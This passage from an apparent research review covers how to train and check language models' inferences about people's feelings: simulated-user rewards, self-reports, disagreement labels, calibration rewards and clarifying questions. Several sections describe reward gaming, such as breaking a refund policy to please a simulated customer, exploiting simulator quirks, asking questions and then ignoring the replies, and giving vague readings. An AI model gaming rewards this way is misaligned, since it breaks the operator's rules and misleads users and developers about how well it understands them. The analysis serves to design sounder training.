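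Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. This is good evidence of reliability, but the three judges may share a bias toward affirmation.

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a simulated seeker with no recorded emotional state, so inferences about the seeker's feelings cannot be checked against one. One model writes the seeker's messages, and another rates the supporter's replies for qualities such as empathy and naturalness. A search through possible continuations estimates which strategy leads to well-rated replies later.

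### EIBench

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, combine a reward per turn with the final outcome. Their 2,222 scenarios are of four kinds. The model may have to comfort someone (support), hold a boundary under pressure (defence), make up for its own mistake (repair) or get to know a stranger (charm). The simulator keeps two numbers from 0 to 100, $a$ for negative emotion and $b$ for the relationship with the model. The outcome score runs from −1 for a clear failure to +1 for a realistic success in that scenario, and the team reports averages multiplied by 100. The reward for a single turn is

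$$r_t=\frac{(a_{t-1}-a_t)+(b_t-b_{t-1})}{200}$$

In training, each reply's credit is

$$A_t=A_{\text{out}}+15\,(r_t-\bar r)$$

where $A_{\text{out}}$ measures how well the conversation ended compared with others from the same scenario, and $\bar r$ is the average turn reward in the conversation. Take three replies with turn rewards of 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, in a conversation with $A_{\text{out}}=0.5$. Their average is 0.01, so the replies receive credit of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.50. The mean is still 0.5. Subtracting the average ensures that the turn rewards only divide the credit among the replies and don't count the conversation's progress a second time.

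The team removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Charm | Defence | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Full method | 37.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 43.5 | 22.4 |
| Without turn rewards | 22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| Without subtracting the average | 14.2 | −2.0 | 7.8 | 23.6 | 10.0 |
| Without a limit on amplifying small differences in outcome | 37.2 | −11.1 | 10.1 | 30.2 | 14.4 |

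Training on the final outcome alone produced less than half of the gain. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that feedback on individual turns can help in emotional conversations, at least when the same simulator provides both the feedback and the final score.

The defence scenarios also reveal a gap in the reward. In one, a customer demands a refund after the deadline, and the model has to refuse without losing the customer's goodwill. But the score measures only the customer's emotion and the relationship, not whether the model kept to the refund policy, so granting the refund would probably please the customer and score well. The trained model's average of 0.2 suggests that it had not learned to give in routinely, but a model that optimised the reward harder might.

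### An effective reply and a correct reading

All these experiments reward the model for how its reply affects a simulated person, or for a judge's estimate of that effect. None rewards it for correctly stating what the person feels, even though the simulator's private thoughts often name the feeling.

The effect of a reply can stand in for the correctness of an inference if a model needs the right inference to find a good reply. Suppose that half of the simulated people in Marta's position are hurt and half are relieved, because they never wanted the extra work. Three possible replies change their scores as follows:

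| Reply | Hurt | Relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort her | +10 | −5 |
| Share her relief | −10 | +10 |
| Praise how she has handled it | +8 | +8 |

A model that reads the person correctly with probability $p$ and replies to match gains $17.5p-7.5$ points on average. That exceeds the 8 points for praise only if $p$ is above about 89 per cent, so a model that is right 80 per cent of the time would score higher by praising everybody. If praise earned only 4 points, replying to match would score higher once accuracy reached about 66 per cent.

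So the substitution works only if a well-matched reply is much better than any all-purpose one. The model must also base its reply on the inference it has written down. And simulated people who feel differently must respond to replies differently, in the way real people do.

The test results fit the idea that a model can learn to please people without getting much better at understanding them. MICA raised the EMPA score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.7 to 58.2, but the model's accuracy on EmoBench's multiple-choice questions about what characters feel and why rose only from 34.0 to 38.7 per cent. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and EmoBench's written answer keys have the usual weaknesses, but a large improvement in understanding people should have shown in the EmoBench results.

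### Simulated and real people

Simulating a person removes label noise about what they feel, because the simulation's record specifies the feeling, as an author does for a fictional character. It is still uncertain whether the rule connecting replies with feelings is realistic. For example, if a simulated person named Marta misses a promotion and the simulator has her cheer up whenever someone praises her, the reward is accurate for her but may be wrong for most people who miss a promotion.

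That rule comes from a language model, and Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's readings were closer to the average reader's than to the author's. A simulated person may therefore react as outsiders expect. She will probably type "thank you" more reliably when grateful than the Belgian customers did, and a policy trained on her would learn to give those words too much weight.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a policy adapts to its simulator. They trained with Qwen3-Max as the user and tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well:

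| Model | Gain with the training simulator | Gain with the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 | 13.1 |

About 90 per cent of the smaller model's gain carried over, but only about half of the larger one's. The smaller model's loss was greatest in support and charm, where the two simulators may apply different standards of warmth. Each simulator model also ranked higher when it simulated the user itself. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max.

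The same study has the best comparison with human judgements. Forty-two annotators played the user from the written profiles, talked to two anonymous models side by side, and chose the one that had handled the situation better, partly by how understood or calm they felt. Over 4,416 comparisons, their ranking of the 15 models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and at 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The annotators ranked Google's Gemini models higher than the simulators did, apparently because Gemini used phrases that put it on the user's side, such as "let's figure this out together".

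These annotators took part in the conversations themselves, so their judgements are closer to self-reports than anything in the SAGE check. But they were acting out somebody else's problem, and they compared whole conversations, so their choices can't show whether the simulator was right about any single turn. The ranking also left out the models the team had trained. This omission matters for training because a simulator can rank ordinary models well and still overrate one trained over thousands of conversations to get high ratings from it.

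### Calibrating and varying the simulator

Developers can change a simulator more easily than a set of annotators' labels. They can write simulated users who hide their feelings or distrust compliments, and switch the underlying model between conversations. This variety makes it harder for a policy to exploit one simulator's quirks, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all the simulators share. To prevent easy rewards, EIBench's simulator is already instructed not to raise trust sharply after one kind line, and to make a strategy lose its effect after the second or third use. Rules like these are still the designers' beliefs about how people react.

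Calibrating the simulator against real people would address the shared mistakes. Researchers could ask real seekers to rate their feelings after each reply, give the same conversations to the simulator, and adjust it until its changes matched theirs. The seekers' ratings in ESConv offer a rough start. But conversations had to show an improvement to be included in ESConv, so a simulator would do well on it even if it had everyone feel better at the end or rewarded empty reassurance. A calibration set would need many conversations that failed. It would also need conversations with the trained policy, since a simulator that is accurate about ordinary supporters may never have been tested on unusual behaviour, such as ten compliments in a row.

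## Ways to supervise emotional inference with a better reference

Hanna tells her brother Jonas that their father will spend Christmas with her. Jonas usually sends her several lines, but this time he answers "ok, makes sense". A model helping Hanna reply writes this step: "His answer is much shorter than usual. People who suddenly write so little are often hurt. Jonas probably feels left out (about 60 per cent likely), so Hanna should invite him for Christmas Eve."

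An annotator who has to give this step a single mark must judge five claims at once, and they need different evidence:

| Part | In Jonas's case | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | his answer is unusually short | his earlier messages |
| Relevance of the cue | people who suddenly write little are often hurt | reports from many people who sent such messages |
| Feeling | he feels left out | Jonas's own report |
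| Confidence | about 60 per cent | reports from many people for whom the model gave this figure |
| Action | invite him | a judgement of whether the invitation is sensible and kind, and Jonas's report of whether he welcomed it |

Observers can validly mark the cue, because they can scroll up and check it. They can also mark most of what matters about the action. They can mark relevance when the cue is absurd, such as the day of the week, but only many self-reports can settle whether short answers usually mean hurt. Only Jonas can mark the feeling, and even his answer can't show that 60 per cent was the right figure, since both a yes and a no are compatible with it.

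Experts' judgements of supportive replies follow a similar pattern. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the experts' median agreement (kappa) was 0.76 on whether a reply explores the other person's experiences and 0.77 on how much practical advice it gives. Kappa was only 0.29 on whether the reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings, and the researchers attribute this low agreement partly to unclear definitions. But the experts also agreed fairly well on how much a reply would make the person feel understood, which only that person could confirm.

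A developer without self-reports could therefore label the cue and the action and leave the feeling unlabelled. The PRM would learn less, but its labels would be sound. The PRM could still catch errors such as the one in PEER where GPT-4o described the start of a conversation instead of the last message.

### Labels from the people themselves

To fill in the blank, someone has to ask Jonas what he felt, preferably soon after he sends the message. The step's label then depends on whether his answer supports the reading. People got better at reading a person when they learned that person's answers, so a model might too.

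*Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues, 2026) collected such answers in 1,002 typed conversations between Japanese crowdworkers. One person told a true story about a given emotion and the other listened. Immediately after typing each message, the writer described in their own words what they had felt or intended, producing 10,020 descriptions. In one conversation, a driver tells of a cyclist without lights who shot out in front of the car, and writes about being relieved to avoid a crash and angry afterwards. GPT-4.1 inferred fear, relief and anger from this message, but the driver had reported feeling happy that the listener understood.

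To compare a reading with the writer's description, the team had a language model split the reading into single claims and mark each one supported, not supported or neutral. If the writer reports only "I am angry", the claim "I am angry that my feelings are not understood" is neutral, because the anger matches but nobody can check the reason. The same scheme would suit step labels because it separates a feeling from its cause and gives the marking model the target's own words to work from.

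In the next table, precision is the share of a model's claims that the writer's description supports, and recall is the share of the writer's claims that the model found:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1, four examples | 20.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, four examples | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on writers' descriptions | 28.5% | 19.7% |

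Training on the writers' descriptions nearly doubled the precision of the small Llama model, and it correctly read the driver as happy to have been understood. This is encouraging, but the model may have learned mainly what people in such conversations tend to report. Joy was the most common emotion in the storytellers' descriptions, although the stories were spread almost evenly over 32 emotions. The experiment also had no version trained on observers' readings of the same messages, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from asking the writers.

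The low precision is due to short descriptions as well as misreading. They contained only 1.35 claims on average, and a driver who mentions happiness may also have been angry. A better procedure would collect the free description first, so that the model's wording can't influence it, and then ask whether the writer also accepts the model's particular reading.

Self-reports are scarce. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and activation. Research using *experience sampling*, in which people are prompted on their phones several times a day to report what they are doing and feeling, suggests that collecting more is feasible. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries received about 11.5 prompts a day for nine days and answered 63.4 per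 cent on average. That comes to roughly 32,000 brief reports, compared with 5,467 labels on emotional states in PEER's dataset. *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 studies, reports a higher average response rate of 81.4 per cent. Both found that people respond more often when something they have just done triggers the prompt than when it comes at a set or random time, so people might be more likely to answer a question sent straight after a message.

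A very quick rating takes less effort but records less. In a small trial, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), users of a mindfulness program rated their mood by choosing an emoji. Their writing became more positive than that of users of a general chatbot, but their mood ratings did not differ significantly. An emoji rating can't distinguish feeling left out from feeling tired, but it can show a developer that people who write cheerfully don't necessarily feel cheerful.

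### Wrong, missing and private answers

Some of Jonas's answers will be wrong, for the reasons given by Nisbett and Wilson and by Schwitzgebel. But one common argument against self-reports, that they are harder to predict, is weak. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) cites a comparison by Yang and colleagues in which people's labels for their own emotions were harder to predict than observers' labels or the emotions that the experimenters had meant to produce. We would expect this even if every self-report were perfect, because an observer's label depends on what is visible, and a model trained on what is visible will predict it more easily.

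Missing answers are a bigger problem. Suppose 30 of 100 people felt hurt when they sent a message like Jonas's, and 40 per cent of the hurt and 80 per cent of the others answer the researcher's question. Twelve hurt people and 56 others reply, so the share who were hurt appears to be 18 per cent instead of 30. Sending more prompts wouldn't correct this. *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* describes how demanding it is for people to interrupt their day for each prompt, and why the sample should represent their ordinary experience. In the European study, the odds of an answer were about a quarter lower at weekends, when people may well feel different. Researchers can record who doesn't answer and when, and can pay a few of those people, chosen at random, for a short follow-up, but they can't force anyone to reply.

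Nor should they try to, because records of what people feel are sensitive. Tanaka and colleagues warn that technology built on such data could be used for surveillance or manipulation. Their participants agreed in advance to the use of their data, and the published dataset contains no identifying information. Developers can follow that example by recruiting volunteers instead of questioning ordinary users, letting them skip any message, and keeping the reports away from employers and advertisers. The volunteers will be more open than most people, which biases the sample. But privacy is at least as much a concern when a model guesses what Jonas felt from Hanna's phone, because he can't refuse as he could if a researcher asked him.

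### Labels that keep observers' disagreement

When nobody can ask the target how they feel, developers can at least record how much annotators disagree. If three of five annotators accept "Jonas feels left out", a majority vote labels the step 1. A distributional label records 0.6 instead, and the model learns to predict that proportion.

Researchers on human label variation argue that such disagreement is often information rather than error. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this idea, called Learning with Disagreements, with datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams predicted either the distribution of labels for each text or the label that each annotator chose. For sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the organisers scored predictions by *Wasserstein distance*, which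 is how much probability must be moved to match the observers' ratings, multiplied by how far. In one item, four observers rated a reply 1, 1, 2 and 3. If a system predicted a 1 with certainty, a quarter of the probability would have to move one place and another quarter two places, giving a distance of 0.75. The winning system's average distance was 0.746, compared with 1.170 for predicting the same typical distribution every time.

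The three best teams first predicted each annotator's answers and then combined the predictions. Examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped systems built on large language models a lot, while the winning team found that age, gender and similar facts added almost nothing. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the answers of a new annotator.

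One team tried process supervision directly. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had a model write ten predictions for each text, with reasoning, and had a second model mark every reasoning step as great, okay or bad. They then kept the prediction whose steps had the best average. In mathematics, the same procedure increased correct answers by 14 per cent on problems from PRM800K and by 18 per cent on a harder set. Here it achieved almost nothing. The figures are distances from the human labels, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a column:

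| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best of ten by step marks | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of all ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best of ten, chosen using the human labels | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Some of the ten predictions were much better, but the step marks didn't identify them. Ruiz and colleagues think the models wrote vaguer steps than in mathematics, which gave the judge little to object to. For example, "Some readers may find this rude" is true of almost any text. Ruiz and colleagues see no conflict in principle between scoring steps and respecting disagreement, and suggest replacing the marks with labels such as "plausible", "implausible" and "vague". This would be an improvement for emotional steps, because an outsider can properly judge whether each label applies.

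This method needs many annotators. If 60 per cent of all possible observers would accept a reading, a panel of five will typically miss that figure by about 22 percentage points, and a panel of 20 by about 11. Most datasets in the competition had around four to six judgements per text. Even a perfect distribution describes only how observers read the text. If they all take "I'm fine" at face value, the label is 1 and doesn't show that some of the people who wrote it were hurt. In the sarcasm dataset, writers also rated how sarcastic their own replies were, so researchers could check how often the writer's rating lies outside the observers' range.

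### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how sure it is. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that comes out best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score does this with the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. For "Jonas feels left out", a confident and a hedged reading compare as follows:

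| | "95% likely" | "60% likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Score if he did feel left out | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Score if he did not | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| Average if 60 in 100 such people did | 0.3625 | 0.24 |
| Average if 95 in 100 such people did | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

Hedging pays when the evidence is thin and costs the model when it is strong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into reinforcement learning. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

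$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One might fear that the model would choose an answer sure to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and avoid every penalty. It doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model honestly states $q=p$, its average reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which is highest for the most probable answer. The honest 60 per cent reading of Jonas earns 0.36 on average, and "Jonas is delighted, 0 per cent likely" earns nothing. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the honest reading would earn about −0.07, and the absurd one would still earn zero and so come out ahead.

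Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions after removing some of the supporting paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence to answer. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.37 with an ordinary reward for correct answers and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy hardly changed (63.0 and 62.1 per cent). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one.

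Calibration may not transfer to new material, however. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a reward based only on the Brier score cut calibration error from 42.0 to 15.7 per cent on the kind of question used in training, but left it at about 33 per cent on grade-school mathematics. A model calibrated on customers' complaints might therefore be badly calibrated on family quarrels. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, which is closer to what a step of emotional inference would need. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate on a single output, and extends the approach to distributions over answers, which might suit cases where someone is both relieved and sad.

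All these experiments used questions with known answers. For feelings, the outcome $a$ has to come from the target, or the model will learn to estimate accurately how likely annotators are to accept a reading. But the method needs only one yes or no per reading, so it doesn't require a panel or a second interview.

A model rewarded for caution could become useless by expressing too much doubt or by giving vague answers. Vagueness is the more serious danger, because the Brier score penalises needless doubt, as the last row of the table shows. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the question determines how specific the answer must be, but a model inferring Jonas's feelings can choose how specific to be. If "upset in some way" is right 85 per cent of the time, it earns 0.72, twice as much as "left out", although it helps Hanna less.

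One remedy is to reward a prediction only for how much it improves on the usual rate at which people report the feeling. If that rate is $b$ and the message justifies a probability $p$, predicting $p$ improves the Brier score by $(p-b)^2$ on average. Suppose 85 per cent of people in Jonas's position are upset in some way, and his short answer doesn't change that probability. The vague reading that he is upset then earns nothing. If only 30 per cent feel left out and his short answer raises this to 60, the specific reading earns 0.09. A model that gives everyone the usual rate would also earn nothing, even though it is perfectly calibrated, because it uses no information about the individual.

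Doubt in the reasoning needn't make the reply hesitant either. For example, Hanna can invite her brother for Christmas Eve just as warmly whether confidence in the inference is 60 or 95 per cent.

### Rewards for asking

Hanna could also ask Jonas how he feels about it. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people predicted another person's answers better after talking to that person, but not after only imagining their perspective. A model, however, has to learn when a question is worth asking and what to ask.

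Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train both skills with a method called CIGAsk. The model may think, ask or answer, and GPT-4o plays a user who knows what the question really meant. A question earns a reward according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$, as a separate, unchanging model estimates it:

$$\text{IG}=\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without it})$$

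If Hanna's question raised the probability of "left out" from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain would be 0.69. If Jonas answered "all good" and the estimate stayed at 0.4, the gain would be zero. The model also receives a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one.

Questions about financial tables often left out the year. On these, the trained 7B model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct ones, against 0.581 for a version trained only to imitate examples, which never asked. Prompting was no substitute for this training, since the untrained model, when left to decide whether to ask, did so more often on clear queries than on ambiguous ones.

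Unlike that simulated user, people don't always know the answer or want to give it. Suppose a reply that fits Jonas's feeling earns 10 points, a mismatched one loses 10, and a question loses 2 because it delays the reply and may annoy him. If he always answers truthfully, asking is better whenever the model's confidence is below 90 per cent. If his answer leads the model to the right reading only 85 per cent of the time, asking is better only when its confidence is below 75 per cent.

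People also differ in how much they welcome questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains household agents that may ask a set number of questions without penalty and earn a reward only for relevant ones, because some users want few interruptions and others don't mind. In the Belgian customer-service chats, Labat and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the emotion labels on customers' messages after a request for information were neutral. Annotators assigned those labels, and the requests were about bookings and parcels, so the result is weak evidence that a brother wouldn't mind being asked whether he is hurt. *HEART* (2026) sorts replies into 15 strategies, including clarifying questions, and found that human supporters use a wider range than models, which rely heavily on a few.

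The main failure is a question that pleases people without improving the inference. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and readier to accept an answer that still contains unresolved problems. A model rewarded for satisfaction would learn to ask and then ignore the reply. The reward should therefore depend on whether the final reading matches the target's report. Researchers should also collect that report before the model asks anything. Otherwise the model could earn a reward by asking Jonas "You feel left out, don't you?" and leading him to report that feeling.

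### A test for a process reward model

None of the four designs removes the need to check the PRM that comes out of it. A decisive test needs conversations that played no part in training. The participants first describe privately what they felt at each message. They then accept or reject several readings, including some that a policy trained with the PRM has written, since such a policy may have found readings that the PRM overrates. Separately, five observers mark the same readings from the text alone. The researchers then make three comparisons of the PRM's scores:

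| Comparison | Counts for the PRM | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| All readings that targets accept or reject | accepted readings score higher, by more than knowledge of the situation explains | the situation alone predicts acceptance as well |
| The typical reading, for typical and atypical people in the same situation | it scores lower for the atypical people | it scores the same for both |
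| Readings that all observers accept | they score lower where the target rejects them | they score the same whether or not the target agrees |

A test of the PRM must compare people who contradict the observers with people whom the observers read correctly. Testing it only on the first group would be unfair, because the PRM has to give identical messages the same score.

A convenient measure is how often the PRM scores a reading the target accepted above one the target rejected, across all such pairs. Chance gives 50 per cent. Suppose observers unanimously accept 1,000 readings, each about a different person, and the targets reject 200 of them. A PRM that had learned nothing beyond the observers' view would usually score between about 45.5 and 54.5 per cent. A result of 60 per cent would be good evidence that it had learned something the observers missed.

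A PRM that fails the last two comparisons may still be useful. If targets accept about 80 per cent of the readings it scores near 0.8, and the same holds at other scores, its scores are valid as probabilities across people who write such messages. Developers could then use it to decide when to ask, but not to certify a reading of any one person. If its scores are also too high or too low, it has failed as a measure of feelings, however well it agrees with annotators. Developers could run the same test on a PRM trained on self-reports to find out whether the annotators' labels caused the failure.

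Researchers could make a first attempt with existing data. Labat and colleagues have labels from participants and three annotators for the same 838 messages, though the participants were playing customers. Tanaka and colleagues have more messages and more immediate reports, but their annotators labelled the writers' descriptions, so researchers would need new observers who see only the conversation.

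Random mistakes in the reports would weaken the result but not make it meaningless. If targets wrongly accept or reject one reading in ten at random, and accept about as many as they reject, a PRM that ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly will appear to rank only 74 per cent correctly. Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking some of the questions twice. Mistakes that match the text are more dangerous because they can make a PRM look more accurate than it is. If Jonas tells the researcher that he is fine because he has just told Hanna so, a PRM that takes his message at face value will be wrongly marked correct. He is more likely to admit that he was hurt if he knows that Hanna will never see his answer.
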